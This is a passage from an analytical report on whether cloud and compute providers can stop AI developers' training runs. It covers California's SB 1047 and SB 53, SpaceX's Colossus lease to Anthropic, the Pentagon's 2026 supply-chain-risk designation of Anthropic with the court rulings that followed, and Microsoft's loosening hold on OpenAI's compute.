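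Anthropic, which rents its compute and so would have faced these checks, also opposed the section. In July, Anthropic (2024) asked the legislature to delete it, arguing that it duplicated existing federal requirements and had nothing to do with developers' own safety practices. The first argument was weak, because Commerce had only proposed its rule for cloud companies, and that rule covered only foreign customers. By August, Anthropic thought the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. It noted that the legislature had not addressed its concern about customer checks, but expected the burden to be manageable if the state applied the law sensibly.

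According to the Senate Judiciary Committee, Wiener argued that the section's customer checks would help prevent "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries" from misusing AI. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection answered the broader complaint about burdens by noting that the bill applied only to models costing more than $100 million in compute. These arguments support the identity checks better than the shutdown duty, because neither covers when a provider should shut down a customer whose identity and purpose it has already accepted.

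Earlier versions of the bill would also have required operators of computing clusters to publish uniform prices, and barred them from discriminating unlawfully or acting anticompetitively in deciding who got access. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models, and could favour some developers over others. Anthropic asked the legislature to remove this section too, saying that it was unrelated to catastrophic risk and might have unintended effects on the market. The final bill left it out. Operators would still have had to be able to stop a competitor's training run, but without the fair-access rule that might have discouraged them from abusing that power.

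### The veto and later state laws

Newsom objected to the bill's threshold, arguing in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024) that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous or more so. The later success of models such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, trained with less than a tenth of the bill's threshold, supports him on this point. But a cloud company can measure a customer's chip use far more easily than it can judge what the resulting model will be able to do. If its duties don't depend on the amount of compute, it needs another signal it can observe, or it has to check every customer.

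In September 2025 Newsom signed a narrower bill by Wiener, SB 53, which still uses 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. Its duties fall on developers, and it does not require cloud companies to identify large customers or be able to shut them down. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or to law enforcement within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, and the bill protects whistleblowers. It also keeps SB 1047's plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research. Anthropic (2025) said it endorsed the bill after considering the lessons of SB 1047.

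New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also regulates large developers and has no equivalent of section 22604. Neither of these two laws gives cloud companies a role in overseeing their customers' training runs, though a less prominent state law from 2026 may contain a provision like section 22604. Where no such law applies, a provider's right to stop a run depends largely on its contract with the customer.

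## SpaceX's lease of its Colossus data centres to Anthropic

One such contract became partly public in May 2026, when Anthropic announced that it would use all the compute at Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX had bought xAI, the developer of Grok, three months earlier, so Anthropic was renting from a direct competitor.

Anthropic badly needed the chips. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had planned for tenfold annual growth but was growing at a rate of 80-fold, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. SpaceX had idle chips. It had built Colossus 1 to train Grok, but Grok never had enough users to fill it, and xAI had since moved its training to the newer Colossus 2. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had also struggled with mismatched chips and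 slow connections between Colossus 1 and its other sites. SpaceX was also about to sell shares to the public, which made a large paying customer valuable.

### The right to "reclaim the compute"

In February Musk called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic". In May he wrote on X that he had spent much of the previous week with senior people at Anthropic, asking how they made sure Claude was good for humanity, and was impressed. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes a second post in which Musk said SpaceX would rent compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", but reserved "the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI harmed humanity.

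It is unclear whether SpaceX has any such right. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*, noted that the condition was missing from the official announcement and might or might not be in the contract. Outsiders can't check, because SpaceX has not published the contract. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter article comparing the two companies' filings, the US Securities and Exchange Commission asked SpaceX in late May whether it had considered filing its agreements with Anthropic. SpaceX replied that they were ordinary business contracts and that the rules did not require it to file them.

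SpaceX summarised the lease in its prospectus, the document a company publishes before selling shares. The passage that Willison (2026) quotes covers the price, the period and the notice clause, but includes no condition about harm. This is weak evidence that the lease has no such condition, since a summary for investors could easily leave one out.

The notice clause matters more than any harm clause, because it lets either company end the lease on 90 days' notice once an initial period has passed. SpaceX told the regulator that it could do this "without adverse contractual consequences". It would not have to give a reason or show that Claude had harmed anyone. A harm clause would add to SpaceX's power only if it let SpaceX cut Anthropic off immediately or during the initial period.

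Musk's condition would also come too late to stop Anthropic from training a dangerous model. It concerns what an AI does, so SpaceX would invoke it after a model had caused harm, when training was over and Anthropic had the weights. SpaceX could then stop serving that model from its own machines and make the next one harder to train. Musk's conversations with Anthropic's staff were closer to an advance check, but they were informal and took place before the lease, not before a particular training run.

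### How the terms changed

SpaceX first published the terms on 20 May, by which time the lease also covered part of Colossus 2. Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

A week later Musk played down the length of the commitment. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* quotes him describing a 180-day lease, kept short at SpaceX's request. He promised Anthropic a "reasonable off-ramp" but said he had warned it that SpaceX might want the chips back if compute became very scarce. Malik (2026) reported in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term* that SpaceX then amended its prospectus on 1 June to include an initial term of three months. That term plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, which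 is probably what Musk meant.

The two companies then enlarged the lease several times. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on 26 October for its own stock market listing, gives the new terms. The table compares them with the terms in SpaceX's final prospectus of June, using Cape Fear Advisors' reading of both documents.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion, from December |
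| Total | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| End of the term | May 2029 | During 2029 |
| Earliest notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April 2027 and the end of May 2027 |

SpaceX could have had its chips back by November under the June terms. The October terms prevent either company from giving notice before January, so for now SpaceX has less power to withdraw than it had in the summer, although Anthropic now depends on SpaceX more.

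### How much training fits into the notice period

The June terms covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips. If each performs 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, the rate used earlier for an H100, then in 90 days (7.8 million seconds) they could perform

325,000 × 4 × 10^14 × 7.8 million ≈ 10^27 FLOP.

That is slightly more than OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic would pass 10^26 FLOP in nine days. If SpaceX gave notice because it was worried about a run already under way, Anthropic could very likely finish the run before it had to leave. It could also put other work aside to finish early.

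The estimate could be too low, because some of the chips are the faster GB200s, or too high, because a single run across both sites would have the slow connections and mixed hardware that caused problems for SpaceX. Colossus 1 alone, with 220,000 chips, could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Under the October terms, $3.1 billion a month would rent about 800,000 chips if Anthropic still pays the same rate per chip, and these could perform 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP during the notice period.

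Giving notice would work better against a run that Anthropic had planned but not started, or one that needed many months. SpaceX could also switch the machines off the same day. Unless the contract allows this, Anthropic could sue for breach, and SpaceX's other compute customers would have reason to worry. They include Google, which pays about $920 million a month, and the AI developer Reflection AI.

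### Serving users and training models

Neither company has published how much of the leased capacity is used to train models, but most of it seems to serve users. The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* describes the compute as going mainly to inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Amodei said the deal was meant to raise usage limits for paying subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits for Claude Code, its programming tool, for many subscribers on the day it announced the deal.

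Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that across the whole company, by contrast, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing for research and development in the first half of 2026 and $2.4 billion on computing to serve its customers. By those figures, research and development took 80% of the total.

The true share may be a little lower. A later article, *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), gives numbers that imply a total compute bill of about $5.6 billion for the second quarter. If the bill for the half-year had been $12.1 billion, spending would have fallen between the first quarter and the second, which is unlikely for a company growing this fast. The $9.7 billion may therefore already include the cost of serving customers, in which case research and development took about 75%. Either way, much of this money pays for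 experiments, not final training runs. The figures also stop in June, before Anthropic had paid SpaceX a full month's rent.

Anthropic can also move work between its suppliers. If it lost the Colossus chips, it could shift users to machines it rents elsewhere and train less, or it could keep training and ration its users' access. It had rationed access before the lease, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX would have no say in that choice. If SpaceX took back the chips to stop a training run, the run might continue on Amazon's or Google's hardware while programmers faced lower usage limits.

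### A landlord with other reasons to refuse

Willison presumed that Musk himself would decide what counted as harming humanity, and called this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic. Musk also runs a company that trains competing models, so if SpaceX took the chips back, it would slow a rival and gain capacity for Grok. In July he promised not to sabotage Anthropic, according to Begeek's *Elon Musk change de ton face à Anthropic* (2026), but the promise gives Anthropic no legal protection. Gene Munster, an investor whom Roytburg interviewed in May, gave the deal an 80% chance of lasting two years, and his main worry was that Musk would change his mind.

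SpaceX has a strong financial reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant. One unnamed customer brought in 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, about $5 billion. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue*, cites a Bloomberg report that this customer is Anthropic, which has overtaken the US government as SpaceX's biggest customer. SpaceX's AI business also made its first profit that quarter. Concluding that Anthropic was dangerous could therefore be expensive for SpaceX.

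That depends, however, on whether SpaceX could find another tenant. In June it told the regulator that it could "easily" rent the capacity to others because frontier compute was scarce. In November the investor Chamath Palihapitiya argued that SpaceX could give notice during a shortage and then offer Anthropic the same chips at two or three times the price, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克回应SpaceX与Anthropic算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report. He expected newly elected Democratic governors to slow the building of data centres, which would leave Anthropic little choice but to pay. Musk answered that the clause worked both ways, because SpaceX would earn less if compute became plentiful and cheap.

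SpaceX has a reason to keep Anthropic as a tenant when chips are plentiful, and to end the lease or raise the rent when they are scarce, regardless of how dangerous Claude is. SpaceX can give notice without explaining why, so neither Anthropic nor the public could easily tell whether it was concerned about safety, wanted more money or needed the chips for Grok. Anthropic would also have no obvious way to appeal, since SpaceX would only be using a right that the contract gives both companies.

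A competitor that leases data centres to Anthropic might still notice a problem that an investor would rather ignore. Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic and profit when it grows, so they may be slow to look for reasons to stop it. Apart from the rent, SpaceX has less to lose if Anthropic fails, and Musk warned about the dangers of AI for years before he started xAI. But someone impartial would need to judge a rival's accusation, and the published terms of the lease do not provide for that.

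### Anthropic's other suppliers

Anthropic has agreed to buy computing from several providers. Kahn counts at least $475 billion in cloud computing commitments, including at least $389.9 billion to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. Some of the rest is to the smaller providers Nscale and Lambda. The trade publication VKTR lists a deal with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts, nearly 1 gigawatt of it by the end of 2026, and another 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip company Broadcom, starting in 2027. By comparison, Colossus 1 supplies about 0.3 gigawatts. Epoch AI describes another arrangement, in which investors lent $34.5 billion to pay for more than a gigawatt of Google's own AI chips for Anthropic to lease.

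If SpaceX alone refused to host a training run, Anthropic could take its saved weights to one of these companies. The move would take time because Google's chips need different software from Nvidia's, and a supplier's machines may already be busy with other work that Anthropic would have to stop. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google's cloud business, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

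How much time would be lost depends on the share of Anthropic's compute that comes from SpaceX, which has become large. In the third quarter Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on compute under short-term commitments, about half of its $9.9 billion compute bill. It did not name the provider, but Cape Fear Advisors points out that the sum nearly matches what SpaceX received from its largest customer. SpaceX's share of capacity is probably smaller than its share of spending, because Anthropic says that short-term compute costs significantly more than what it buys under its long contracts. At the June price, the lease came to about $5.30 per chip-hour, more than twice the $2 used in the earlier examples for an H100, though newer chips may explain part of the difference.

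The replacements will also take time to arrive. Anthropic has about $213.8 billion in commitments that either depend on conditions, such as a supplier finding finance or a site, or can be cancelled. It expects to pay nearly all of that money after September 2027, but SpaceX can give notice from January. Losing the Colossus chips between those dates would be a serious setback and would probably delay Anthropic's next large training run. It could prevent the run only if the other suppliers also refused to provide compute, for instance under pressure from a government.

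### Will the lease last beyond mid-2027?

In November Anthropic appeared ready to end the lease before SpaceX did. Its executives reportedly told financial analysts that the lease would not continue past the middle of 2027, according to *Anthropic与SpaceX算力协议据悉难以长久 马斯克秒回* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 东方财富网. Musk replied on X that SpaceX would happily take back all of the compute, but that he suspected the opposite would happen. SpaceX was still supplying the chips at the time of this exchange, which came a day after IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* (2026) reported his jibe that Anthropic could create the superintelligence it feared.

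The reported date is plausible. If Anthropic gave notice on both agreements as soon as it could, the second would end around the end of May 2027. Anthropic has told investors that it plans to replace short-term compute with cheaper long-term capacity, and Cape Fear Advisors had already concluded that SpaceX would be the first supplier Anthropic dropped. But the account of the meeting is second-hand, and the two companies may still have to negotiate a price, which gives both a reason to sound relaxed about ending the agreements. If demand for Claude grows faster than the new data centres, Anthropic may need the Colossus chips for longer than it plans.

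SpaceX's leverage should therefore peak in the first half of 2027, when it can give notice and Anthropic is still waiting for much of its other capacity. After that, Anthropic could end SpaceX's power over its training by moving the work to other data centres.

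## The Pentagon's attempt to cut Anthropic off from its suppliers

In February 2026, a few months before the SpaceX lease, the US government tried to cut Anthropic off from all of its large suppliers. The dispute was about how the military could use Claude and had nothing to do with training runs.

### The order of 27 February

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department now calls itself the Department of War, ordered that its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". He met Dario Amodei on 24 February and gave Anthropic three days to agree. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes two threats he made at the meeting: to designate Anthropic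 a supply chain risk and stop the department's partners from working with it, and to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth wrote on X that he was having Anthropic designated a supply chain risk, and that "no contractor, supplier, or partner" of the US military could conduct "any commercial activity" with it. The ban took effect immediately, although Anthropic was to keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months.

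Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia all do business with the US military, so the ban, read literally, covered the companies that supply most of Anthropic's compute. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein said on a Lawfare podcast that on the broadest reading the ban was "effectively a death sentence", because Amazon and Google, two of Anthropic's main cloud providers, were defence contractors. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, called the ban "attempted corporate murder" in Axios' *Former Trump official* (2026) and said that Nvidia, Amazon and Google would have to give up their investments in Anthropic.

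The order was also hard to carry out as written. The Pentagon used Claude through partner companies' platforms, so six more months of service would have required those partners to keep dealing with Anthropic.

### What the formal notice covered

On 4 March Anthropic received a formal letter, dated 3 March, that was much narrower than Hegseth's post. It cited section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which Congress passed in 2010 to protect military computer systems from attacks through their suppliers. The law defines a supply chain risk as the risk that an adversary might sabotage, tamper with or otherwise undermine a national security system in order to spy on it or disrupt it. The secretary may keep a risky supplier's products out of such systems, including products that reach them through another contractor. He must first find in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available,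 and tell Congress which alternatives he considered.

Section 3252 does not let the secretary stop contractors from doing unrelated business with the supplier. Anthropic said this on the evening of Hegseth's post. After the letter arrived, it told customers that the designation affected only their use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The law firm Willkie Farr & Gallagher, whose client alert TechInformed summarises, was more cautious and called the scope of Hegseth's order disputed. It also said that using section 3252 against an American company appeared to be unprecedented. The government had previously used it against foreign companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei.

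Hegseth made a second designation under section 4713 of title 41, a broader procurement law from 2018. Anthropic (2026) challenged that designation in a separate case. Hegseth's post on X, which he did not withdraw, covered the rental of chips to Anthropic, but neither designation did.

### How the suppliers responded

Microsoft was the first to respond, on 5 March. *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as 'supply chain risk'* (O'Brien and Toropin, 2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers had studied the designation and concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. Google took the same position the next day, and Amazon intended to do the same, according to heise online's *Amazon, Google and Microsoft strengthen Anthropic's position*. All three would keep offering Claude to customers outside defence.

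These statements were about selling Claude, with little about renting chips to Anthropic. But a company that thought Hegseth's ban was binding could not have done either. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California later listed harms including a lost contract and worried questions from more than 100 business customers, but it listed no loss of compute.

The arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, by contrast, said it would follow the president's and the Pentagon's direction and find other AI suppliers. It expected "minimal impacts" because it did not depend on any single supplier. Lockheed risked much more by annoying the Pentagon than by dropping Claude. The comparison with the cloud companies isn't exact, though, because Lockheed does mostly military work, where even the narrow designation applied.

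The cloud companies had much more money at stake in Anthropic. They rented it chips and resold its models, and Amazon and Google were also investors. Google had invested another $1 billion in January 2025, according to Republic World's *Google, Amazon, Microsoft Back Anthropic AI for Civilian Use Despite Pentagon Ban*. The Pentagon also needed the three companies' services and would probably have struggled to punish them all at once. The companies chose to keep doing business with Anthropic three weeks before any court had ruled, so the first real limits on the order were their own interests and their lawyers' reading of the statute.

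### The government's case and the two court rulings

The Pentagon argued that the military must decide how to use the tools it buys. According to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"*, officials thought mass surveillance and autonomous weapons had too many grey areas to argue over individual cases with a private company. Hegseth told Congress that Anthropic's restrictions themselves created national security risks (Tiron, 2026, *Pentagon Notifies Lawmakers Anthropic Is a Supply-Chain Risk*). Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, wrote in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. He cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned how a contractor used Claude in a military operation.

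Anthropic sued in California on 9 March, saying that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it and that Hegseth was punishing it for speaking publicly about the dangers of AI. On 26 March Judge Rita Lin blocked the ban on commercial activity, Trump's directive and the section 3252 designation in an *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges under the 2018 law, declined to suspend the other designation. According to MeriTalk, the court weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm" to Anthropic against interfering with the military's choice of AI during a war.

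In August Lin ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. By then the government had conceded that Hegseth had no statutory basis for the ban on commercial activity, and it did not defend the ban. It had also stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and instead claimed that Anthropic could secretly build its own moral judgments into a later version. Lin found that the real motive was to punish Anthropic for its public criticism, which violated the First Amendment. She noted that the day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei they were "very close" to a deal. In her view, openly refusing a contract term was not sabotage, and the Pentagon remained free to buy its AI from another company.

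Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, replied in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin had given too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when an important supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to that concern and upheld the second designation on 25 September by two votes to one (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). The 2018 law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working as intended, and the majority held that this applies even to someone with good intentions. Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and the Pentagon would need new versions. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deception, not at a contractor's "honest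 and upfront" restrictions.

The majority's argument is a plausible reason to keep Claude out of military systems, but not to stop Amazon from renting chips to Anthropic for civilian work. The ruling did not revive the ban on such rentals.

| Measure | What it would stop | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's ban on commercial activity | Any business between Anthropic and a military contractor, including compute rental | Blocked in March, ruled unlawful in August |
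| Section 3252 designation | Use of Claude in national security systems | Blocked in March, set aside in August |
| Section 4713 designation | Use of Claude in the Pentagon's systems, by the department or its contractors | In force, upheld in September |

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. The case was still open in November, according to Krumins and Ligon's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to agree to rehear the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major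 cases since 2018.

Fortune (2026) reports that by June the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work from Claude to other models. Other parts of the government continued to work with Anthropic, including on its Mythos model.

### If the suppliers had complied

Anthropic rents almost all of its hardware, so an immediate cut-off by Amazon, Google and Microsoft would have stopped most of its training and most of its service to customers. Anthropic would then have lost most of its income. A compute veto that blocked one training run would have been far less destructive.

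Anthropic could have saved its models if it had kept copies elsewhere or had a little warning. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2 terabytes at 16 bits per weight, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection can copy in under half an hour. A copy saved partway through a training run is several times larger, but would still take only hours to transfer.

Finding other machines would have been much harder. Anthropic would have lost three suppliers that are among the five companies holding most of the world's AI compute. Smaller providers without military contracts might have helped, and the wording of the ban did not clearly prevent Nvidia from selling chips to them. But a provider with 10,000 spare H100s, running at 40% utilisation, would have needed 289 days for a run of 10^26 FLOP and nearly eight years for one of 10^27 FLOP. Anthropic would also have needed the same chips to serve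 its customers.

The injunction came 27 days after Hegseth's post. A cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 9 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so Anthropic could have lost most of a 10^26 FLOP training run on a cluster that size. Anthropic waited ten days to sue, but it would probably have gone to court sooner if its machines had stopped. A judge can also issue an emergency order much faster than Lin issued the injunction.

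Even a quick court order might not have restored Anthropic's compute. Lin's injunction restrained the government but did not require any cloud company to do business with Anthropic. A supplier that still feared losing military contracts could have continued to withhold service, leaving Anthropic to sue it for breach of contract.

A slower withdrawal would have done much less damage. If the suppliers had taken six months to withdraw, the time Hegseth allowed for the Pentagon's own transition, 100,000 H100s could have performed about 6 × 10^26 FLOP before the deadline. That is more than the estimated total used to train Grok 4, so Anthropic could have finished a very large run while looking for other providers.

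Anthropic seems more likely to have survived a few weeks without compute than six months, given how much of its income depended on running Claude. A firmer estimate would require knowing how much cash it had in February and how long its customers would have waited, and neither is public. The two sides were still exchanging contract drafts on 4 March, and with its machines off, Anthropic would probably have accepted the Pentagon's terms long before it ran out of money. Training would then have resumed, and the only lasting effect would have been a military contract without Anthropic's two limits.

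### Government contracts as leverage over compute

The Pentagon tried to put pressure on Anthropic through suppliers that wanted to keep the Pentagon's business. This kind of pressure requires no control over chips and no knowledge of what a developer is training. It can also reach a developer that does no government work, as long as the developer's compute providers do. Its strength depends mainly on how much more a provider would lose by refusing the government than by dropping the developer.

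The cloud companies' response is weak evidence that they would resist a government in general, because here they had a good legal argument and a financial reason to use it. If Congress passed a law allowing an agency to order a provider to stop serving a developer, their lawyers would probably advise them to obey, and the law could protect them from a breach of contract claim. The two procurement laws in this case would be a poor basis for stopping a dangerous training run, because they protect the government's own systems and don't cover what a developer trains for other customers.

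Hegseth also made his order unusually easy to challenge by announcing it on social media and attacking Anthropic's "arrogance" in the same post. Lin relied on his words as evidence of retaliation. If an official had instead privately told three cloud companies that future contracts were at risk, Anthropic would have had much less evidence to show a court. Lin observed that the Pentagon could enforce the ban by "quietly declining" to sign new contracts with companies that ignored it. Her injunction forbids this, but a company that loses a bid may never learn why.

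Cautious companies may also go further than the law requires. After the September ruling, Blank Rome lawyers suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. Industry Trade Associations (2026) had supported Anthropic in the appeal, and their members feared similar treatment. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label. On the majority's reading, that threat might also work on a cloud company, since a provider that runs military software can switch it off.

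Anthropic has more to lose from such pressure now than it did in February. More than four-fifths of the cloud commitments Kahn counted are to Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, and all four work for the US military.

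## Developers that own their clusters

Hegseth's order threatened Anthropic because Anthropic rents its chips from other companies. Google, Meta and SpaceX train their leading models mainly on machines they own. If a Google data centre manager refused to host a training run, Google's chief executive could overrule the manager the same day without another company's agreement.

### Who owns the chips

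Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google, the largest owner, has around 25% of all AI compute sold since 2022. About three-quarters of that is on TPUs, the chips Google designs itself. Google also uses its chips for much besides training. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind, which develops the Gemini models, had a little under half of Google's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The rest went to cloud customers such as Anthropic and to Google's advertising and other products.

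SpaceX told investors in its May 2026 prospectus, quoted by Willison, that it was training Grok 5 at Colossus 2 while renting capacity to other companies. Its computing business had 1.7 gigawatts of capacity by the third quarter, according to the Ukrainian news report *Успіх SpaceX у сфері штучного інтелекту перевершує очікування інвесторів* (Сизов, 2026). OpenAI used about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

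Meta owned chips worth about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, roughly 80% of it from Nvidia and the rest from AMD. Epoch AI estimates that about half of the working chips were used by Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's frontier AI division, and that the rest were mostly used to choose posts and advertisements for Meta's social networks. Meta has also begun to rent computing capacity, under a $14.2 billion contract with CoreWeave and a $10 billion one with Google, but probably little of that capacity was running by the end of the year.

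The table gives Epoch AI's estimates of what five leading developers used for research, training and serving their models in December 2025.

| Developer | Compute used (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Cloud companies |
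| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceX's AI division | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | SpaceX |

The middle estimates of the compute these five developers used add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. OpenAI and Anthropic rented nearly all of their 2.9 million, and Meta rented perhaps 90,000. About half of the total was rented and half belonged to the developer's own company, though the ranges are wide. The rented share may be higher now, because SpaceX has leased a lot of capacity to Anthropic and OpenAI planned to triple its spending on compute in 2026. It could fall if OpenAI and Anthropic start to buy their own compute, which both are reportedly interested in doing, according to Epoch AI.

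### How Microsoft gave up its hold on OpenAI

OpenAI once depended on a single outside company for computing. In July 2019 Microsoft (2019) announced a $1 billion investment in OpenAI and an exclusive computing partnership. An exclusive supplier is well placed to stop a training run, because a customer it turns away can't lawfully go to anyone else without its consent. The announcements only summarise the contracts, so it is unclear whether Microsoft was free to turn OpenAI away.

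In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal (Microsoft, 2025). OpenAI now had to give Microsoft the chance to supply any new capacity before going to another company. Microsoft could not use this right to block a training run, because if it declined an order, OpenAI could place it elsewhere. Microsoft also said it had "approved" OpenAI's plan to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training, which suggests that OpenAI had needed its permission until then.

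On 28 October 2025, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal to supply OpenAI's computing. In the same deal OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to OpenAI (2025), and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI came to about 27%. Axios' *What to know about OpenAI's new deal with Microsoft* (2025) explains why this suited both sides. OpenAI had committed to $1.4 trillion of infrastructure spending and hoped eventually to add $1 trillion of capacity a year, far more than Microsoft would have wanted to finance. Microsoft couldn't afford to keep up with that growth as the exclusive supplier, so it preferred a very large order.

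A joint statement by Microsoft and OpenAI confirmed that after October, Microsoft's cloud, Azure, was still the only host for some of the interfaces through which other companies' software calls OpenAI's models. An amendment in April 2026 ended this remaining exclusivity. OpenAI can now serve all its products from any cloud, though Microsoft is still its "primary cloud partner" (Microsoft, 2026) and new products normally appear on Azure first. Microsoft could cause OpenAI serious trouble by withdrawing, because it is one of OpenAI's main suppliers, along with Oracle and CoreWeave. But it can no longer stop OpenAI from taking a training run to one of the others.

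The October agreement also limited Microsoft. It gave Microsoft the right to pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, on its own or with other partners. But if Microsoft used OpenAI's intellectual property to do so before OpenAI had declared that AGI existed, its models would be subject to compute thresholds. OpenAI said only that these were significantly larger than the systems used to train the leading models of the time. So Microsoft, which owns enormous clusters, accepted a ceiling on some of its own training because it wanted something that OpenAI could withhold. The announcement did not explain how OpenAI would check Microsoft's compute totals, and the April 2026 announcement does not mention the thresholds.

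### OpenAI's new sites

OpenAI left its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft by renting compute from more providers. Even the sites that carry OpenAI's name often belong to other companies. At the New Mexico site in OpenAI's Stargate data centre programme, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. Epoch AI expects the site to hold about 5.1 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2028, nearly three times what OpenAI used in total at the end of 2025.

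*OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing* (Hsiao, 2026) described OpenAI as turning from building compute to renting it. OpenAI signed the 20-year lease in August, for about 8 gigawatts of computing equipment on the site of a former uranium plant. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, will build, own and operate the data centre, according to OpenAI (2026). The announcement does not specify who will own the chips. If OpenAI buys them, SB Energy could still cut off the power and cooling, but OpenAI could in principle move its machines to another building.

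Nvidia will supply all the AI hardware at the Ohio site and is helping to finance the project. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that Nvidia agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else takes it. If SB Energy then had to sell the site, Nvidia would pay up to $105 billion to cover any fall in the site's value. Nvidia would therefore have a large financial reason to keep supplying OpenAI with chips, even if it had concerns about OpenAI's next model.

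### Who could still refuse an owner

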